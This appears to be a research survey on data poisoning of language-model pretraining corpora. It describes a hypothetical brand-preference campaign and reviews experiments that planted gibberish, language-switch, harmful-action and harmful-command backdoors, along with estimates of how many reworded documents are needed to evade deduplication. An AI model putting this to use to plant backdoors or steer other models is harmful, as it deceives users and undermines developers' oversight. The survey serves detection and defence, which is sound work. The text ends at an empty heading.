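# Detecting coordinated campaigns of reworded poisoned documents in web-scale pretraining data

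## What a campaign of reworded documents is and what a defender can see

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from a pretraining corpus, the text on which developers first train a model to predict what comes next. Most of this text comes from the web. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the training text for one model, Claude Opus 5, is more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That is too much for people to read, and anyone can publish a web page, so someone who wants to steer a model can put text online and hope that a developer trains on it. Researchers call this data poisoning. A poisoned document is one that someone plants for this purpose, and a campaign is a set of poisoned documents that one actor plants with a single aim.

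The simplest campaign would post the same text repeatedly, but developers already remove copies routinely. A campaign whose pages all make the same point in different words is much harder to find because no two pages look like copies. Detecting such a campaign is still an open research problem for defenders, who are usually the developers building the corpus.

### How a web corpus is made

A corpus starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Some developers run their own, and many also use the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a new crawl roughly every month. Anthropic lists both kinds of source. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains.

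A saved page is mostly code, so an extraction tool removes the menus, advertisements and formatting and keeps the main text. Filters then drop pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short or full of symbols, or are in the wrong language. The language filter can remove a large share of pages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, reports that only about 40% of extracted documents were classified as English. Deduplication then removes repeated documents, usually by keeping one from each group. The remaining documents are used for training, often after a further selection for quality.

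*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for nearly every step. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. Simple filters left 38.8 billion, removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass to cut long passages that recurred across the corpus left 9.7 billion. The team then ran a quality classifier, a small program that gives high scores to text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of the web pages.

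Most of the copies that deduplication removes do not come from attackers, because crawlers revisit the same page for years and sites copy each other. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing exact copies reduced twelve years of Common Crawl from 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion, so a defender who treated repetition alone as suspicious would flag most of these documents.

### Backdoors, belief manipulation and a running example

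Poisoning can aim to plant a backdoor or to manipulate beliefs. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd string of characters. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted one that made models answer in gibberish whenever they met the trigger. They also tried belief manipulation, which has no trigger and makes the model favour a claim or preference in ordinary use, for example by always recommending HP printers over Epson ones.

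The difference matters a good deal for detection. Documents that plant a backdoor usually share an unusual string, the trigger, even if the defender doesn't know what it is, while documents that plant a belief may share only the belief.

In a hypothetical campaign, someone wants chatbots to tell people that Brand A portable heaters are safer than Brand B heaters. They place 250 pages on 200 unrelated websites, with each page arguing the point in different words. The pages include a parenting blog's account of a cold winter, a buying guide, and a long answer on a home-repair forum. The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of quite different sizes. It does not follow that 250 would be enough to shift a belief.

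We also assume that all 250 pages are already in the corpus, which is generous to the attacker. The chance that a text placed on the web ends up in the final corpus, called its inclusion probability, can be well under 1%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a probability that low for comments on other people's web pages.

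### Copies, near-duplicates and semantic duplicates

"Duplicate" can mean several things, and the methods for finding duplicates differ accordingly. Here is a sentence from the heater campaign with three kinds of duplicate:

| Version | Text | Three-word sequences in common with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In our tests Brand A heaters stayed cool to the touch, so they are safer than Brand B heaters. | – |
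| Exact copy | In our tests Brand A heaters stayed cool to the touch, so they are safer than Brand B heaters. | 17 of 17 |
| Near-duplicate | In our tests Brand A heaters stayed cool to the touch, so they are much safer than Brand B heaters. | 15 of 20 |
| Semantic duplicate | If you worry about burns, skip Brand B and buy Brand A, whose casing never gets hot. | none |

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each document, and identical documents get identical codes. Changing a single letter changes the code, so this method misses any copy that isn't exact.

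Near-duplicates share most of their wording. The standard tool for finding them is MinHash, which uses short fingerprints to estimate what fraction of all the distinct word sequences in two documents appear in both. The extra "much" in the table breaks two sequences and creates three new ones, which leaves 15 in common out of 20, or 75%. *Olmo 3* also used 75% as its target similarity level for removing near-duplicates from its collection of academic PDFs.

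The semantic duplicate says the same thing and scores zero. To catch it, a program has to compare meanings, and the usual way is through embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

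cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. The pair (3, 4) and (4, −3) gives 0 because those arrows are at right angles. A group of documents whose embeddings lie close together is a cluster. It is possible to search for nearby embeddings in large collections. For *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded about 190 million web pages and looked up the nearest neighbours of documents in samples of up to 100 million.

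Kazdan and colleagues define semantic duplicates as documents with the same underlying meaning but different surface forms, including translations. They add that meaning has layers, so two documents can agree on the broad point but differ in the details. The 250 heater pages share a conclusion, but one rests on a burn test and another on a story about a toddler, so they are semantic duplicates only in a loose sense. We would have to measure how close together their embeddings lie, because we can't infer it from the definition.

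### Why a single page gives nothing away

Read alone, each of the 250 pages is an unobjectionable product opinion, like many others on the web. Graf and colleagues point out that the usual corpus filters judge documents individually and were not designed to spot planted text. More elaborate filters have the same limit. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores every document on qualities including factual accuracy and coherence, and has a separate classifier for sensitive content. A readable page about a heater would probably pass all of these checks, since no reference work settles which of two heaters is safer.

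The campaign may be detectable only as a group, because 200 sites with no visible connection all reach the same narrow conclusion about the same two brands. Results from a related problem, where a chatbot fetches a few web pages to answer a question and some of them are poisoned, are somewhat encouraging. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that the planted texts were closer to each other than to the honest ones in 896 of 900 cases. In that setting, however, the question has already narrowed the search to a few pages on one subject.

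A defender has to find a campaign's pages among all the other documents in a corpus. In the Olmo 3 pool of 9.7 billion documents, a campaign of 250 pages would make up about one document in 39 million. Comparing every document with every other would take about 47 billion billion comparisons, so any practical method has to take shortcuts and will miss some matching pairs.

### What the defender holds and what is missing

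The defender has more than text to work with. According to *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014), a Common Crawl record contains the page's address, the date of the visit, the server's IP address, the technical headers the server sent, and the raw page. A companion file lists the links on each page. Common Crawl also publishes maps of which sites link to which, and the one for June to August 2026 covers 119.7 million domains and 2.5 billion links. Any of this could supply a coordination signal, meaning a sign other than wording that documents share an author. One such signal would be 60 of the 200 heater sites sitting on one server, or all linking to the same shop.

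Much of this information is lost early, however. Common Crawl's text-only files keep the address and crawl date but drop the links and server details, so a developer who starts from those files has to go back to the raw records for them. Deduplication loses information too. The *Olmo 3* report acknowledges that its procedure discards the number of copies of each document. The team regarded a high count as a weak sign of good quality, while a defender looking for poisoning would take roughly the opposite view. This loss is avoidable. One corpus on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, has fields for each document's number of duplicates and the size of its near-duplicate group.

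Dates are limited evidence of when a page was written. The crawl date is the day the crawler fetched the page, which may be years after someone wrote it. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that Resiliparse, the extraction tool used for the Olmo 3 corpus, does not reliably recover publication dates, so the CORTEX pipeline adds a second tool.

Earlier snapshots of the same page can partly fill the gap. Of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl, Paris and colleagues count 0.7 billion at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited, so roughly two thirds of the pages should have an earlier snapshot to compare with. If an article from 2019 did not mention heaters in June but had a paragraph praising Brand A in August, somebody added the paragraph in between. Graf and colleagues suggest this kind of check for user comments. A new page has no earlier version, and an edit may be innocent.

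The defender also never had account records. A social network has records of which accounts posted something, when they signed up and where they logged in from, while a crawler collects what a logged-out visitor can see. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) that its crawler does not access pages that need a password or a sign-in. A username under a forum post may end up in the corpus as text, but the account records behind it won't.

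The defender's worst handicap is probably not knowing which claim the campaign promotes. Someone who suspected a heater campaign could find every page that mentions both brands and read them all in a few days. Without that hint, heaters are one subject among millions, and the defender has to search for any group of pages that agree more than they should.

### How to score a detector

Recall is the share of a campaign's documents that a detector finds, and precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the campaign. If a detector flags 1,000 documents, including 200 of the 250 in the heater campaign, its recall is 80% (200/250) and its precision is 20% (200/1,000).

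High precision is hard to achieve in a large corpus. A detector that finds all 250 pages and wrongly flags only one innocent page in a million would still raise about 9,700 false alarms over 9.7 billion documents, giving a precision of 2.5%. Low recall by document is less of a problem, because one can also count recall by campaign. A detector that found just 20 of the heater pages would have a recall of 8% by document, but those 20 might be enough for an investigator to find the rest.

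### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Corpus builders already remove redundant text because repetition makes training less efficient, and they do not need to know who wrote it or why. A tool that merged all 250 heater pages into one would remove most of the campaign's weight in the training data without anyone learning that there had been a campaign. It would also remove most of the weight of 250 honest reviews that happened to agree.

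To detect coordination, a defender has to judge whether the same person or group produced pages that look independent. Similar wording or meaning is only a hint. If Brand B heaters really did start catching fire, hundreds of owners would write much the same complaint within a month without coordinating. Links, hosting and timing can help the defender distinguish a campaign from genuine complaints like these.

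A defender needs different evidence to judge whether a coordinated group of documents is malicious. Newspapers run the same syndicated column, shops rewrite a manufacturer's press release, and health charities ask their supporters to blog about an illness in the same week. These are all coordinated, and nearly all are harmless. To tell the heater campaign apart from them, a defender would want to know who paid for the pages and whether they hid it, but that information is mostly missing from the corpus. Knowing whether the claim is true might not settle the matter either. Brand A may well be the safer heater, but a developer would still have to decide whether a model should learn to recommend it from 250 covertly planted pages.

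## Training experiments on how many poisoned documents are needed

A detector needs to find any campaign large enough to change a model, so its designers need to know how few documents that takes. Researchers measure this by planting a known amount of poison in a corpus, training a model on it and testing how the model behaves. Most results require training a new model, which is expensive, so the models are much smaller than commercial ones. Most of the experiments also plant backdoors, such as making the model output gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase, because these are easier to score than a slight shift in the model's preference for a brand.

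### Early experiments with percentages

Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. The models then went through instruction tuning on example conversations and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers use stages like these to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after both stages: the gibberish backdoor, a backdoor that made models repeat their prompts, and belief manipulation. A backdoor meant to get round safety training did not.

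To test belief manipulation, the team wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as the false claim that California is larger than Texas. Each comparison had 40 questions for the poisoned documents and 10 for testing. If the poisoned data were split evenly, each comparison would get about a million tokens. The poisoned models were more likely than clean ones to assign a higher probability to the planted answer than to the alternative.

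The team tried smaller amounts only for gibberish, their strongest attack, which still worked at 0.001% of tokens, so they did not find the smallest amount that works for attacks on beliefs. Because every model read the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment also could not separate the effect of the percentage of poisoned tokens from the effect of their number. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion poisoned tokens, a hundred times what these models received at that percentage.

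### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues designed their study to separate the two. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, for eight combinations of model and corpus. They tested each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and repeated each test three times, for a total of 72 models.

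Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then by 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would continue normal text normally and produce nonsense after the trigger. The team measured the nonsense by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

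Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the text before it, p₂ that of the second, and so on. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the average perplexities. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, since the text had visibly broken down at that level.

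The backdoor worked in models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents, but in none trained with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a 22-fold difference in share had little effect on the outcome.

The threshold may be well below 250 poisoned documents. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after seeing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500. The run with 100 seems to have ended just before that point. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250.

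These experiments don't establish a threshold for a campaign like the one about heaters. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents all contain the same rare string followed by noise, and they make no claim. Ordinary text hardly ever contains such a string, so the model learns no other response to it from the rest of the corpus. The effect of the heater pages would also depend on what other web pages in the corpus say about the two brands.

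### Other behaviours need other numbers

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from a published snapshot of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, taken halfway through its original training. They mixed in poison at rates from 0.1% to 5% of the data. For a given number of poisoned samples, the backdoor's success rate was about the same at every percentage.

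In a further test, they took three Pythia snapshots, from early, middle and late in training, and trained each on a few batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. (A batch is the set of samples a model processes before each update of its parameters.) All three switched language reliably after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. Four batches is about 4,100 samples, far more than 250, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team found that models needed more poisoned samples when these were bunched together. The reason may be that the effect depends on the number of separate updates that include some poison. In a real corpus, poisoned pages would be spread thinly.

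The number also depends on training settings. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset, the language switch took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters.)

A more elaborate behaviour required more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters so that, from a certain date, it would add a hidden harmful action to the task a user had asked for. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The model never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, but often learned it with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, the result depended largely on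 chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested the effect of trigger complexity directly by fine-tuning four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to be present, and the number of examples needed grew with the number of strings. In another, the trigger depended on a list of 16 numbers. When only one secret position in the list mattered, one model's accuracy rose from 58% with 100 triggered examples to 91% with 10,000 (guessing would give 50%). When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, accuracy stayed at about 50% even with 10,000 examples, so some triggers may be too complex to implant with any number of examples.

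These experiments all study the condition that triggers a backdoor, and a planted belief has no such condition. Beliefs may still be hard to plant. Even with a simple claim like "Brand A heaters are safer", a model has to recognise the claim in many wordings and then apply it to questions that appear on none of the pages.

### Varied documents that state one rule

One pretraining experiment used documents that resemble a reworded campaign quite closely. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The poisoned documents covered many subjects in many formats, but all stated the same rule, that a certain trigger calls for a certain harmful computer command. The team then used only clean data to train the models further as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on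 a computer.

At 0.1% of tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the harmful command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking string, and on 10.5% when it was a rare one. A prompt counted if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, which favored the attacker. The team reports that 0.0005% of tokens corresponds to 2,500 documents, so 0.1% would be about 500,000.

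They tested smaller amounts only with the rare trigger and the largest model:

| Poisoned documents (approximate) | Share of tokens | Prompts on which the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

Each row is a single training run, and the 20.0% comes from the best of the three runs that averaged 10.5%. The attack did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which is probably noise. The effect at the bottom of the table is real in the sense that the command never appeared without the trigger, but it is very weak.

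Hu and colleagues needed far more documents for a strong effect than Souly and colleagues did. That fits the idea that harder behaviours take more poison, but it doesn't establish it, because Souly and colleagues tested base models, whereas Hu and colleagues tested models that had been through three more rounds of training. Their documents would also be easier for a defender to detect than the heater pages, because they share a trigger and a fixed command, and a search for unusual strings might find at least the command.

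### What later training removes

A planted behaviour affects users only if it survives the rest of training. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the language switch slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and did not claim a pattern.

Fine-tuning removed the planted behaviour much faster. After 250 update steps on 2,000 examples, the success rate in Pythia fell almost to zero. But the examples were German questions with English answers, so they trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so well. The gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' models and the harmful command in Hu and colleagues' both survived ordinary later training, though they were planted with much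 more poison.

### Brand preferences

The experiment closest in aim to the heater campaign is the training half of the study by Graf and colleagues. They chose three pairs of rivals (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers for each pair. The answers favoured the first company for various reasons, such as safety, comfort or cost. Of each 60, 40 went into the training data and 20 served as a test.

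The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Poisoned text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of those tokens. The test compared the probability of an answer favouring the planted company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the clean base models scored 52% to 55%.

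All the poisoned base models shifted towards the planted company. The score of the 1.3-billion model rose from 52.5% to 63.7% at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, and to 71.5% at the highest. This model was trained on 40 tokens for each of its 1.3 billion parameters, or 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000. Graf and colleagues' simulated comments average 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 520,000 tokens is about 10,400 comments. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The two campaigns therefore contain similar amounts of text, although the one made of comments has about 40 times as many items.

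The same calculation for other runs brings out a pattern that the percentages hide. The table lists nine of the fifteen in order of poisoned tokens, with the shift in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size:

| Model size | Poison as share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift in base model | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
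| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

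A poison share of 0.001% shifted the smallest model's brand preference by 3 points and the largest model's by 11. Runs with similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, even when the share differed tenfold. This was true of the 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models at a little under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Adding more poison made hardly any difference beyond 2 or 3 million tokens. In base models, a brand preference seems to depend on the amount of poison rather than its share, much as the gibberish backdoor does.

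The last column shows that instruction tuning on clean conversations removed most of the shift, especially in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When Graf and colleagues used plain text without labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the shift in the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 18.2 points to slightly below zero. With only 20 test texts per pair of companies, a remaining shift of two or three points may be noise.

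Zhang and colleagues did find planted preferences after both instruction and preference training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poisoned data doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, since Graf and colleagues used up to 52 million tokens for a single pair of companies. The two teams used different tuning data and different tests, and either difference could explain it. It remains unclear whether a planted brand preference would usually persist in a finished chatbot, and will until someone runs both procedures on the same models.

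Another reason for caution about the 10,400 comments is that Graf and colleagues had only 40 texts per run. Each text must have appeared about 260 times at the lowest rate in the largest model, and about 26,000 times at the highest. Deduplication would have reduced this poison to 40 short texts. Whether a campaign of 10,400 different wordings would work as well depends on how far the effects of reworded copies add up, which separate experiments would have to test.

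### Number or percentage

The evidence so far suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In probably the cleanest test, Souly and colleagues kept the model the same size and trained it on half, the usual amount or twice the usual amount of clean text. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. In fine-tuning, too, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch language, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Pallakonda and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different behaviour.

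Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret because a larger model usually reads more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues point to these opposing effects as a reason why the number of poisoned documents needed might stay roughly constant. In Hu and colleagues' results, success with the ordinary-looking trigger rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest on the same amount of data, which fits with larger models learning more from each example. Very large models might need fewer poisoned documents if learning ability grew faster than dilution, and would need more if it grew more slowly.

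Percentages may still be the right measure for attacks meant to make a model worse at everything, because the poison has to outweigh a good deal of clean text, while a campaign about heaters only has to affect answers on that subject. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the damage to a model's predictions of ordinary text roughly follows a power law, C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted to the data. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies and did not vary the number and the share separately, so their result doesn't settle the dispute.

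The experiments also don't settle whether poison should be counted in documents, tokens or separate encounters during training. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page bigger, which suggests that the number of tokens matters. The Pythia runs with bunched poison suggest that the number of separate encounters matters. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues varied document length while keeping the total amount of text fixed, so treating 10,400 comments as equivalent to 250 long documents is a guess.

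### The range a detector has to cover

The largest model in these experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas large recent models are trained on trillions. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds at larger scales or for more complex behaviours. To show how much difference this makes, the table scales the two results to a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, roughly 40 times larger, assuming first that the number of poisoned documents matters and then that their share of the corpus does.

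| Effect in a base model | If the number matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 long documents | about 9,600 long documents |
| Shift of 11 points in a brand preference | about 10,400 short comments | about 2 million short comments |

The figures in the left-hand column seem more likely on present evidence. All four figures refer to text that reaches the corpus, so an attacker would have to place more than this on the web. Anyone who wants to influence a finished chatbot would need at least the amounts in the lower row, since most of the shift in that row disappeared in tuning.

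A sensible test of a detector would therefore include campaigns of about 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 documents, and at least one in the millions. In a pool the size of Olmo 3's, 2 million poisoned documents would be about one document in 5,000, enough to distort the corpus's coverage of a narrow subject. But a campaign of 250 would stand out by volume only on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about.

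The failure at 100 documents suggests that Hu and colleagues are too pessimistic about the smallest attacks when they argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough. If a defender removed 150 of 250 gibberish documents, the remaining 100 would probably do nothing. Against 2,500 such documents, the defender would have to remove 2,400, or 96%, to get down to the same level. There is no known level at which the effect on beliefs vanishes. In Graf and colleagues' smallest model, 26,000 tokens, or about 500 short comments, were still associated with a 3-point shift before tuning.

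## Training experiments on whether reworded copies add up

Deduplication would remove most of the repeated text that Graf and colleagues used to shift brand preferences, so a real attacker would have to keep rewording the claim. Whether that works depends on how much a model learns from the hundredth rewording of a claim compared with the hundredth copy. If it learns as much from the rewording, the attacker's only extra work is writing the different versions. If it learns a tenth as much, the campaign has to be ten times larger, which gives a defender more to find.

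### Which way a document pushes a model

For each document, the training program calculates how every parameter should change to make that document's text more probable. This list of changes, one number per parameter, is the document's gradient with its sign reversed. A gradient can be pictured as an arrow, like an embedding, so cosine similarity can also be used to compare two gradients. Two documents whose gradients point the same way push the model towards the same change and reinforce each other.

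Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 educational web pages and made six altered versions of each. Three were translations into Chinese, French and German. The other three had about 5% of the characters swapped, about 5% of the words dropped, or every other letter capitalised. For a range of models, they compared each page's gradient with the gradients of its altered versions, using pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

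In the weaker models, several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated English page. Language or capitalization affected closeness more than meaning did. In stronger models, the altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated pages were. This effect grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of it in fewer steps.

To explain this, Kazdan and colleagues split a document's gradient g into three parts:

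g = μ + δ + ξ

The global part, μ, is the same for every document. The semantic part, δ, is the same for all documents with the same meaning, and the surface part, ξ, belongs to one particular wording. They then define a share, ρ:

ρ = average of |δ|² / average of |g − μ|²

ρ is the fraction of a document's own push, measured by squared length, that comes from its meaning. It is also roughly the cosine similarity to expect between the gradients of two rewordings once μ is subtracted. If the rewordings' surface parts are unrelated, their contribution to the dot product of the gradients averages to zero, which leaves |δ|² in the numerator and |δ|² + |ξ|² in the denominator. The measured similarities still include μ, so they don't measure ρ directly, but their rise suggests that ρ grows as models improve.

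Kazdan and colleagues see this as a problem for developers, who get less new information from each additional page. An attacker would want this redundancy. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and each document's push is one unit long. Over 250 rewordings, the semantic parts all point the same way and add up to 250 × √0.1, or about 79 units. The surface parts point in unrelated directions and add up to only √250 × √0.9, or about 15. With 250 exact copies, the semantic total is the same, but there are also 237 units of push towards one particular wording. On this model, an attacker who rewords a claim gives up only the memorised wording, which isn't needed to spread a belief.

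The sum treats the model as fixed, but the model changes after every batch. We also don't know ρ for pages like the heater campaign's. A translation keeps nearly all of a text's content, whereas the heater pages share little more than a conclusion, and the team did not test free rewriting. They also did not train models on reworded text. They used exact repeats as a stand-in because they considered their models, which had up to 344 million parameters, too small to recognise semantic duplicates.

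### Memory for exact wording

Experiments that did train on altered copies were less favourable to the attacker. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wanted to give authors a way to prove that a developer had trained on their books. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, assigned each passage to a different book, inserted ten versions of it there, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books.

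To test whether the model had memorized a passage, the team measured the model's loss on it, which is high when a model predicts a text badly, and divided that by the loss of a second model that had not been trained on the books. A low ratio suggests memorization. The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen one the team had left out. Guessing would give 0.5.

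| Versions of the passage in the book | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens changed in each | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens changed in each | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Altered copies add up, since even heavily changed ones produced higher scores than a single copy. But the versions share both wording and meaning, so these scores don't show which of the two the model responded to.

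The revised study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), partly separates the effect of changing more tokens from the effect of choosing replacements that don't suit the context. It converts each result into the number of exact copies that would produce the same score. A version with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth 0.65 of a copy if the new tokens suited the context and 0.54 if they were random. With 15 suitable replacements, it was worth 0.52. Replacing five more tokens therefore lowered the value slightly more than making the ten replacements random.

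The team also had three language models paraphrase the passages freely. The paraphrases were worth between 0.13 and 0.34 of a copy, and those that kept more of the original phrases were worth more. Versions with 15 random words in them were worth more than any of the paraphrases, at 0.43. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mostly on shared wording, though they don't rule out a small role for meaning. The paraphrase test can't settle whether meaning plays a role, because the team did not control how much wording the paraphrases kept.

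They also caution that their models were small and that they continued training existing models instead of starting from scratch. Kazdan and colleagues' results partly support that caution, because small models are the ones where surface features dominate.

A more basic difficulty is that the test measures whether a model recognises one exact passage. *FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where a model can reproduce its training text, from factual memorisation, where it can give the content in other words. Someone who wants chatbots to recommend Brand A needs only factual memorisation.

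### Learning facts from copies and paraphrases

The best-known result on factual memorisation is strong evidence that rewording helps models learn facts they can later use. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as where each was born, and tested them on the other half. Models trained on one biography per person could memorise the text but could rarely answer questions about it. A follow-up, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports 9.7% accuracy for these models and 96.6% for models trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in varying order.

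The contrast is probably less extreme on the real web, because the main training data for these models contained only biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers into the main training, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one wording per person. Accuracy also rose for people with a single biography when others in the data had several. A web corpus contains many questions and many facts in varied wordings, so a model trained on it may be able to use a fact that appears in only one wording.

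*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) used more realistic models and found hardly any advantage for paraphrases. The researchers resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and inserted passages about invented subjects. Each passage appeared ten times in the same words, ten times in different words, or once, with 100 training steps between appearances. They then tracked the probability the model assigned to key phrases, both in the original sentences and in new ones.

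The copies produced larger gains than the paraphrases at first, even on sentences worded differently from the passage. But the model forgot the copies faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods were about level. Across three stages of training, forgetting was slower with paraphrases in seven of nine comparisons, tied in one, and faster in one.

Batch size may explain why the two studies disagree. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with batches of different sizes. With small batches, the model began to overfit after about 20 passes over the same text. It learned the wording at the expense of everything else, and its test results got worse. Paraphrases delayed this to about 40 passes. Larger batches, which mix in more unrelated text at each step, prevented most of the damage without any paraphrasing. Allen-Zhu and Li used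 batches of 96 sequences, and Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048. Pretraining normally uses large batches, so Chang and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to a web corpus.

### Different treatments of the same subject

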